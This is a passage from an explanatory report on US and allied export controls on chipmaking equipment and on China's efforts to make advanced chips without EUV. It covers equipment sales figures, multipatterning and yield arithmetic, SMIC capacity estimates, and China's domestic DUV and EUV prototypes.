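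Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese chipmakers' orders for the 1980i, which they were still allowed to buy, nearly tripled, while their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero, according to the House Select Committee. The buyers said the 1980i machines were for older generations of chip. The committee suspects that some went to advanced production, but it does not trace any particular machine from one factory to another.

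A rule based on companies has a different weakness, because a listing covers only the legal entities it names. SMIC operates through separate companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. If it sets up a new one, American suppliers can sell to that company without an Entity List licence until BIS notices and lists it too. They would still need a licence if they knew the new company made advanced chips, but the company has an incentive not to tell them.

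Being on the list did not stop SMIC from getting equipment either. BIS had promised a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Little equipment fits that description, since a factory can use most of its machines for several generations of chip. The House Select Committee obtained the records of two toolmakers, which made 262 licence applications for SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024. BIS approved 149 and refused 27. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved equipment was very likely not advanced.

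### What happened to the affiliates rule?

BIS tried to deal with new subsidiaries through its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. Under this rule, any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies automatically faces the same licence requirements as its owners. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the exact share or apply for a licence.

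The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce under which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended the truce, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the date to 10 January 2027. The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains.

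Even if the rule were in force, there would still be ways around the Entity List. The rule would cover a listed company's subsidiaries but not its sister companies under an unlisted parent, an arrangement common in China's state-owned chip industry. For example, one investment group owned by the city of Shenzhen holds the chipmakers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei as well as the chipmaking equipment company SiCarrier. BIS has had to list such companies one at a time. The rule would also do little about machines that ASML ships from the Netherlands, which mostly need no American licence.

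BIS issued another rule in November 2026, but it concerns AI chips and remote access to them, not chipmaking equipment. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and for large data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), an article on an investors' website.

### How much equipment does China buy?

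The best public account of these sales is an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from five companies: ASML, Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data covered financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the companies' figures were accurate and did not look for violations of the law.

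Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, which was 39% of the companies' combined revenue. Spending had risen 66% from about $23 billion in 2022. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the 2024 total.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted entities", its term for companies on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, along with their known affiliates. Only the Entity List restricts exports, so many of these sales were legal and needed no licence. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services to companies that already counted as restricted. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American firms together sold $786 million. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined total for ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

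A listing reduces sales by the companies that have to obey it, but it can come late. In 2024, two of the American toolmakers earned only 2% of their worldwide revenue from companies that were already restricted. The share rises to 20% if companies restricted by February 2025 are included. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the US government would soon restrict rose by about $2 billion.

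The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected its sales to substitutes for the restricted companies. That is possible, but part of the pattern would appear even if Lam had not done so, because BIS looks for companies that are building advanced factories, and those companies buy a lot of equipment just before BIS lists them. Some may also have hurried to buy because they expected to be listed. The committee wants much tighter controls and tends to choose the more alarming interpretation, but its sales figures are useful either way.

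For ASML, the committee gives the share of machines that went to China:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and about 247 of them (about 59%) went to China. China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue because it cannot buy the expensive EUV machines.

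CSIS says that ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China, while IO+ says 33%. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure is a share of system sales, meaning new machines, and the lower one is a share of total revenue, which also includes servicing and upgrades. 33% of ASML's €24.5 billion in system sales is about €8.1 billion, and 27% of its €32.7 billion in total revenue is about €8.8 billion. Both figures would be consistent if ASML earned roughly €0.7 billion from servicing and upgrades in China.

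Either figure is higher than ASML's chief executive had forecast, which was that China would make up "a bit over 25%" of system sales in 2025. Bloomberg forecasts that China will provide about 20% of total revenue in 2026, according to CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026). China's share could fall even if sales there do not, because ASML's EUV revenue from other countries is growing so quickly.

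### Parts and repairs

The United States restricts repairs more tightly than its allies do. American citizens, residents and companies may not support advanced chip production in China without a licence, even by servicing a machine that is already there. This rule does not apply to ASML's non-American engineers. When the House Select Committee reported in October 2025, no allied government had imposed a comparable restriction on services.

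The Netherlands controls many of the things an engineer might need for a repair. The current list is in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). For the 1970i and 1980i, it covers specially designed parts and software, as well as the technical knowledge needed to use the machines. A lens element made for a 1980i would therefore need a licence, but a standard screw would not. Dry machines are not on the list, so ASML can generally send parts for them from the Netherlands without a licence.

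The list also covers equipment that would speed up an immersion machine by 1% or more, which is about three extra wafers an hour for a machine that handles 330. Without this clause, ASML's upgrades could have raised the output of machines that China already owned. The Netherlands also controls software that optimises DUV masks, and some tools that measure alignment and find defects.

ASML still has a substantial repair business in China, including a centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of these applications when the House Select Committee reviewed them. Repairs may still have continued, because ASML could send other items from the Netherlands without asking BIS.

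SemiAnalysis warned in early 2023 that the deal between the US, the Netherlands and Japan left out parts, repairs, photoresist and mask-making tools. The Dutch rules now cover some of the parts. SemiAnalysis argues that Japan could halt any country's chip production by withholding photoresist.

Companies that build chipmaking machines in China also need foreign components. BIS has put several of these companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell to them. The House Select Committee wants BIS to apply the foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker on the list, so that suppliers in other countries would need an American licence too.

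## How does China make advanced chips without EUV?

Chinese factories print the finest layers of an advanced chip with immersion DUV machines, using several exposures or etching steps where a factory with EUV would need one. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018. SMIC was making and selling 7 nm chips by 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). This method, called multipatterning, takes more machine time and gives each chip more chances to fail, and both problems get worse as the lines get finer.

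### Multipatterning step by step

An immersion machine can print lines as close as about 77 nm apart in one exposure, which is twice the 38.6 nm half-pitch calculated earlier. The transistor gates in TSMC's 7 nm process are only 57 nm apart.

The simplest way round this is to print the layer in two halves. The factory first prints every second line, 114 nm apart, which is easy for an immersion machine. It etches these lines into a hard mask, a tough film that protects the layer below. Then it coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, prints the missing lines in the gaps and etches again. The hard mask now holds all the lines, and a final etch copies them into the layer below.

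The two sets of lines have to interleave exactly. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 28.5 nm wide, but the second exposure lands 2.5 nm to one side, which is the overlay ASML quotes for two different NXT:1980Fi machines. The gaps will then alternate between 26 nm and 31 nm. In wiring, the narrower gaps make short circuits more likely.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of this error, because a deposited film sets the position of the extra lines and the factory does not need a second exposure to make them:

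1. The factory prints temporary lines (mandrels) at twice the final pitch.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin film of even thickness, which covers the tops and sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. The walls (spacers) stay behind, two for each mandrel.
5. It uses the spacers as a mask to etch the layer below.

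This produces twice as many lines as the machine printed, so the lines can be as little as 38.6 nm apart. Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first spacers as the new mandrels. This produces four lines for each printed line, and they can be about 19 nm apart.

Small errors in mandrel width still make the spacing uneven. One gap is as wide as the mandrel that was removed from it, and the next gap is the space that remains. If a mandrel is 1 nm too wide, one gap grows by 1 nm and its neighbour shrinks by 1 nm. In quadruple patterning, errors in the thickness of the first film add to the unevenness.

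Spacers also run all the way round each mandrel, so they form closed loops. To turn these loops into a circuit, the factory needs at least one more mask to cut them in the right places. This brings back the overlay problem, because if the lines and gaps are each 10 nm wide, a cut centred on one line can be off by only about 5 nm before it touches the next. Cuts too close together for a single exposure have to be split across two or more masks.

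### What do the extra steps cost?

A 7 nm-class process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks for the transistors and the first two layers of wiring. TSMC's N7+, a 7 nm process that uses EUV, needs about 10. These figures come from a comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for the whole chip, and say the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each. Compared with one exposure per layer, that adds 12 to 36 exposures across 12 layers, or 15–45% of 80. They estimate a larger increase in immersion machine-hours, with Chinese factories using one and a half to two times as many per wafer as TSMC. Both figures could be right, because many of the 80 steps are coarse enough for dry machines, while the extra exposures all require immersion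 machines.

More steps also mean more defects, because the yield formula adds up the defect densities of all the steps. Suppose each of nine extra masks, with its etching and cleaning, adds 0.01 defects per square centimetre. A 137 mm² phone processor would then keep about 88% of its previous yield, but a 400 mm² AI die would keep only about 70%.

Extra masks also slow production. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a bare wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Multipatterning probably explains only part of that gap, since TSMC's older 7 nm process used it too. The long production time also makes it harder to improve the process, because engineers who change an early step may wait most of a year to see how it affects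 finished chips.

TrendForce (2025) says multipatterning becomes increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nm because of its cost and yield problems. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that multipatterning becomes steadily less competitive for the most critical layers at 5 nm and below. ASML's chief executive told analysts in July 2026 that even memory makers are replacing it with single EUV exposures because they cost less. SMIC cannot switch to EUV, and Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that its 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's.

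### SMIC's processes

SMIC names its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and so on. The newest in mass production is N+3, which SMIC uses to make Huawei's Ascend 950 processors. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, about half the density of TSMC's N3P.

Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser, at 137 million transistors per square millimeter. Huawei will probably use it first for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. TSMC aims to be making 1.6 nm-class chips by then and 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029. SMIC also plans an N+5 process, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense throughout.

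Huawei nevertheless projects that the Ascend 970 will perform four times as well as the 950. If N+4 improves performance by a factor of 1.2, other changes must supply the remaining factor of about 3.3. Epoch AI expects most of that gain to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or both. Each chip would therefore use more of SMIC's wafers.

These densities are less certain than they look. Huawei's own roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone processor, which is more than Epoch AI gives even for N+4. Huawei and Epoch AI most likely calculate density differently. A chip has both dense and looser blocks of circuitry, so the average depends on which blocks are included.

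There is even less physical evidence. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, but the engineers who opened it found logic dies made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained these through a shell company, so the teardown is not evidence about SMIC's process. The figures in this section for SMIC's yields, production times and capacity are analysts' estimates.

### Why did Huawei shrink its dies?

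Huawei's 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its next chip, the 950, contains two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, because it was moving from TSMC's dies to SMIC's less mature process.

The yield law shows how much the change could help. At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre:

665 mm² die: e^(−0.3 × 6.65) ≈ 14%

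400 mm² die: e^(−0.3 × 4.00) ≈ 30%

The true defect density may be lower. Tom's Hardware reports a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 0.14 for SMIC's 7 nm process, around double that of TSMC's N5 and N6. The table gives the results for all three levels, not counting waste at the wafer's edge.

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
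|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC's N5 and N6) | 63% | 76% | 67 | 134 |
| 0.14 (SemiAnalysis, for SMIC) | 39% | 57% | 42 | 101 |
| 0.30 (assumed) | 14% | 30% | 14 | 53 |

At 0.3 defects, the smaller die gives Huawei 2.2 times as much working silicon from each wafer. At 0.14 it gives about 1.5 times as much, and at TSMC's level only 1.2 times. Shrinking the die therefore makes much more sense at SMIC than at TSMC, but the finished package has 40% less logic unless Huawei adds more dies.

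A yield figure means little without the die size. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that yields on SMIC's 5 nm process are as low as 20%. If that estimate refers to a 137 mm² phone processor, the process would have about 1.2 defects per square centimetre, which is very poor. If it refers to a 665 mm² die, the defect density would be about 0.24, which is better than the 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with a 70% yield.

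### How many wafers can SMIC make?

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calls this estimate conservative, but the estimate may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Tom's Hardware also puts SMIC's capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wafers a month in 2025. If 45,000 of those wafers were at 7 nm and below, at most 5,000 would be left for the older processes included in that total.

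Either estimate exceeds what Huawei's current AI chips require. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. At 53 good dies per wafer, that takes about 30,000 wafers a year, or 2,500 a month. Even if each wafer yielded only 14 good dies, as with the larger dies, it would take fewer than 10,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conclude that high-bandwidth memory, not logic, limits Ascend production.

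SMIC gives only a fairly small share of its capacity to Huawei's Ascend dies because phone processors yield better and so make more commercial sense, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei is adding its own factories, which Patel and colleagues expect will free up capacity at SMIC for other AI chip designers, such as Cambricon.

### The imported immersion fleet

China probably has far more immersion machines than SMIC's advanced lines need. The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a think tank in Washington, estimated the number in September 2026 in *DUV Immersion Lithography*, a report by Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) gives the breakdown:

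| ASML model | Estimated imports, 2012 to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | about 270 |
| Newer immersion models | 28 |
| Older immersion models | about 45 |
| Total | about 343 |

The estimate covers Chinese-owned chipmakers and leaves out foreign companies' factories in China. CTS did not subtract machines that the owners have since retired or re-exported, so the number in working order is probably lower.

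More than half of the fleet arrived in 2024 and 2025. CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in the first year and 89 in the second, for more than $13 billion in total. That is about $73 million each, within the $60–80 million range that Brown gives in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*.

The yearly figures are plausible, but ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm them, as Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* points out. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres apply China's 70% share to that number and get about 90, the same total as CTS. CTS may have relied on that share too, in which case the two estimates are not independent.

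Other published totals differ mainly because they count different things. Figures of 270 or just under 300 leave out the older immersion models, which are less suitable for 7 nm production. DIGITIMES counts 444 lithography machines imported from the Netherlands between 2019 and 2023, but that includes dry machines. CTS's numbers leave at most 164 immersion machines for all the years before 2024, so the two counts are compatible. An ASML manager's figure of about 1,400 machines in China, reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, includes measuring equipment as well. (The 600 in that headline was a mistranslation.)

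Chinese-made machines add little so far, with five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, according to Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught US China squeeze* (2026).

### From machines to wafers

A rough calculation shows what this fleet could do:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month / immersion exposures per wafer

Fedasiuk and Torres put the NXT:1980Fi's speed at 275–330 wafers an hour. At 275, a machine running nonstop would make about 200,000 exposures a month. Maintenance, test wafers and repeated exposures take up some of that time. If they take up 30%, about 140,000 exposures are left. The number of immersion exposures each wafer needs is also uncertain, but a reasonable range is 50, if dry machines do many of the coarser layers, to 80, if they do few. One immersion machine can then support about 1,750 to 2,800 finished wafers a month.

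| Wafers a month at 7 nm and below | Machines needed at 50 exposures per wafer | Machines needed at 80 exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 (Patel and colleagues, end of 2025) | 16 | 26 |
| 100,000 (SMIC's reported target) | 36 | 57 |
| 500,000 (reported goal for 2030) | 178 | 285 |

By this estimate, SMIC's advanced production uses less than a tenth of the imported machines. Most of the others presumably make memory or older logic chips. CXMT alone should reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and it depends on immersion multipatterning for its newer memory chips.

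Chinese companies could use some of these machines for advanced production without moving them. CTS suggests they could carry half-finished wafers from one factory to another and do some of the steps in each. That would be slow and could contaminate the wafers.

CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 910C-equivalent chips a year if the factory had enough of all other equipment. The calculation above gives 150,000 to 240,000, assuming 14 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip. Wasted dies at the wafer's edge and packaging failures would bring this range closer to the CTS figure.

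Brown told ChinaTalk that controls on etching and deposition machines also hold back Chinese production, though he expects China to replace those machines sooner than lithography machines. He and Khan therefore calculated what China's current lithography machines could produce if lithography were the only limit and every machine made AI chips. They found that through 2035 China's AI chip output would still provide only about a tenth as much computing power as that of the United States.

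### LogicFolding

In the long term, Huawei plans to get round the density limit by stacking one logic die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but each square millimetre of the package holds two layers of them. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Designers already stack memory dies, joining them with solder bumps. Those bumps are too large and too far apart to connect two halves of the same logic circuit. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which presses the two surfaces together so that their copper pads join directly. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and energy.

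Huawei is starting with phone processors. It reports that its first folded processor, for the Mate 90 phone in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint than the 2025 model, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. Density doesn't double because Huawei has folded only part of the chip. The company plans to raise density from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Two full layers at the 2025 density would hold only about 310 million, so the 2031 target requires denser layers or more than two of them.

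The first Ascend processor with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone processors because it makes heat harder to remove, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts while a phone processor uses perhaps 10.

Yield is the other problem. If the factory bonds two whole wafers together, it cannot choose which dies to pair, and both have to work:

stack yield = (e^(−defect density × area))² = e^(−defect density × 2 × area)

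A stack of two 400 mm² dies has the same yield as one flat 800 mm² die, about 9% at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, even if the bonding never fails. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would raise the yield, but Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers. Stacking also doesn't reduce the lithography needed, because the factory still has to print every layer of both dies.

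China has some advantages here. It has a large packaging industry, and its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in production. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond the dies, but they cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections that taller stacks need.

Nvidia will probably stack logic before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the unfolded Ascend that Huawei plans to ship in 2028.

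## What lithography machines has China built?

China has dry DUV machines that work in factories, immersion DUV machines that are only now reaching factories for testing, and at least one EUV prototype that gives off light but has not made a working chip. The builders of the immersion and EUV machines publish almost nothing, and most of the evidence about these machines comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

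### Who is doing the work?

The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission oversees the effort, under Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of President Xi Jinping. Chinese state media have said Ding runs the country's semiconductor strategy, according to Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation. Reuters' sources say Huawei coordinates the work of thousands of engineers at companies and state research institutes across the country. One source says Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

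Much of the money comes from the state. The third round of China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has $47.5 billion, and its managers are directing more of it to lithography and chip design software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* mentions an announced investment of $43 billion in EUV lithography alone, which may be largely the same money. Either sum is well above the €23 billion that ASML spent on research and development between 2019 and 2025, but the Chinese money must pay for many competing projects.

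Four companies come up repeatedly:

- SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) dates from 2002 and is China's leading supplier of lithography machines. It sells dry ones.
- SiCarrier, in Shenzhen, has close links to Huawei and makes many kinds of chipmaking equipment. It showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025.
- Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate founded in Shanghai in 2022, developed an immersion DUV prototype.
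- Aishengna is a state-owned company in Shanghai that has taken in teams from both SMEE and Yuliangsheng to produce immersion machines.

In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. According to Tom's Hardware, Aishengna may be the first result. But the company dates from August 2023, so the government must have had such a plan well before the appeal.

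### SMEE's dry machines

SMEE's most advanced product on sale is the SSA600 series, a dry machine that uses 193 nm light to make 90 nm chips. The company announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800, in 2023. No factory has put it into service, according to Tom's Hardware, and state media published and soon deleted a claim that SMEE had successfully developed it.

The industry ministry made a similar claim in September 2024, when it listed two Chinese DUV machines as important breakthroughs. It did not name the manufacturers and said the machines had not yet reached the market, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"*.

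SMEE's government contracts better show what it can deliver. In December 2025 it won an order worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a machine using 248 nm light, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. That accuracy is good enough for coarse layers, but in the double-patterning example given earlier, where lines and gaps should all be 28.5 nm wide, a 15 nm error would leave gaps of 13.5 nm and 43.5 nm.

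SMEE has machines in regular use. In November 2026 it displayed a model of a newer dry platform, which can use either 248 nm light or the older 365 nm "i-line" light. The company says several machines have run for long periods at leading Chinese logic and memory makers and have contributed to more than 10 million wafers, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. SMEE claims that the image quality matches that of foreign rivals but concedes that it is still catching up on overlay and throughput.

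Six machines could process ten million wafers in about two years, if SMEE is counting each pass through a machine and each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour for 92% of the year (the operating rate SMEE reports). At that rate, one machine makes about 800,000 passes a year. SMEE has real production experience, but CSIS puts its share of the world market at only 4% even in i-line machines, its strongest category.

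### The Shanghai immersion machine

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine, code-named Mount Everest, from Yuliangsheng. SMIC hoped to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to factories for testing by the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has officially confirmed this.

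In July 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The expected customers are SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry.

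Reuters' account of the production effort comes from one unnamed person, but corporate records support parts of it. Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital from two state-owned shareholders and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The records do not show that the machine exists or how well it works. Aishengna has no website and has never described its operations publicly.

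The reports also disagree about deliveries. Reuters expected the machines to reach customers during 2026, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Tom's Hardware says the first machines are for validation, in which a factory checks that a new machine works on its production line before relying on it.

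The Aishengna machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multipatterning. The "28 nm" is a process node, not a line width. Aishengna has not published the machine's throughput or overlay, which a chipmaker would need to judge those claims. ASML's NXT:1980Fi handles 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm.

If the Chinese machine exposes 131 wafers an hour, as ASML's 2007 immersion machine did, it could support about 840 to 1,340 finished 7 nm wafers a month, with the same allowances for downtime and number of exposures as in the earlier estimate for the 1980Fi. Five machines could support 4,200 to 6,700, or roughly a tenth to a seventh of the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025. These figures assume that the machine's overlay is good enough for multipatterning, and there is no public evidence that it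 is.

Five machines a year is also very few compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML typically ships. Even if Aishengna builds all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027, they will add only about 7% to the estimated 343 that Chinese chipmakers have imported.

Reliance on foreign parts limits the production rate. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware blames supplier delays for holding output to about five machines in 2026. A wider Japanese export ban could therefore interrupt production, even though China wants the machine partly to protect itself against such bans.

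Analysts at JP Morgan wrote after the reports that producing a handful of machines is different from producing ones that factories can rely on for thousands of wafer runs. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* predicts that factories will use the Chinese machines mainly for 28 nm chips in cars and household appliances. That would still help advanced production a little, because using one on a 28 nm line could free an imported machine for finer work.

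### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. Tom's Hardware says it has not exposed a wafer, which would mean it has not printed even a test pattern.

According to Reuters' sources, former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse engineering ASML's machines. The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists, who know ASML's technology well and have less to lose professionally than people still working in the industry. The sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without them.

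China began recruiting semiconductor specialists abroad in 2019. It offered them help with buying a home and a bonus for joining, with a minimum of between 3 and 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000–700,000). Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. One veteran engineer who joined the Shenzhen project received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At the project, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

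ASML has limited ways to stop this. European privacy law restricts how far it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in another country. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

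The Shenzhen team gets some of its parts by taking apart older ASML machines. It also buys components from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hide the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. (Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.)

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the dismantled machines are presumably DUV models. DUV machines could supply useful mechanical and electronic parts, but not a tin-plasma light source or multilayer mirrors.

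About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and workers earn a bonus when they put a component back together. Staff on Huawei's semiconductor teams often sleep at their workplace and may not go home during the working week.

The mirrors appear to be the biggest problem. According to one source, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics found a way to bring EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start operating in early 2025. The optics still need a lot of work, and Reuters' sources say the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

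After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, engineers made the prototype many times larger to get more power. It now fills almost an entire factory floor. Its size need not be a serious weakness, because a Chinese builder could assemble the machine permanently inside the factory that will use it, whereas ASML has to ship its machines around the world. But a larger machine needs equally accurate mirrors and stages, and heat and vibration can disturb them just as easily.

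Nobody has published the prototype's source power, resolution or overlay, so it is impossible to say how many years of ASML's development it has matched. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and commercial chips followed in 2019. The Chinese team should need less time because it knows which approach works. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if its light source is powerful enough, reliable and doesn't produce too much contamination. Reuters did not report whether the source meets any of these conditions.

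The main claims are reasonably well sourced. Two people confirmed the prototype's existence and condition, and a third supported the account of Huawei's role. The account of the Changchun institute's contribution comes from one person. The Chinese government did not respond to requests for comment, and no outside engineer is known to have examined the machine.

Other reports about Chinese EUV are weaker. In March 2025, Chinese media claimed that Huawei would start trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it. Tom's Hardware mentions a separate account of a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary. That prototype has also reportedly produced nothing.

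### Other Chinese light sources

Several Chinese groups are publicly developing EUV light sources. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex, which Tsinghua University alumni founded in 2024, showed one at an industrial fair in Shanghai. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser, runs continuously for over 100 hours, and uses 90% domestic components.

All of these figures come from Langdao. The company did not switch the source on at the fair, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which summarises an analysis by Tom's Hardware. Langdao has not explained whether the 90% refers to the number of parts or their value. EconoTimes, in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), could not verify that the unit on display was the 15-watt model.

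The place where Langdao measured the power matters as well. ASML quotes the power at the intermediate focus, the point where the collected light enters the rest of the machine. Tom's Hardware thinks Langdao's figure is for light at the plasma, before any collector. If a collector caught half of that light and reflected 70% of what it caught, only about 5 watts would reach the intermediate focus:

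15 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 5 watts

A second group, led by Zhao Yongpeng at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts by a different method. A laser vaporises the fuel, and an electric discharge then heats the vapour into plasma. This method needs less laser power, but the electrodes sit close to the plasma and wear out. Western companies tried discharge sources but abandoned them. Only one complete EUV lithography machine shipped with this type of source, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*.

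The earlier estimate of ASML's exposure times implied that each wafer needs about 8,200 joules of EUV light from the source, a figure that can be used to convert these powers into exposure speeds.

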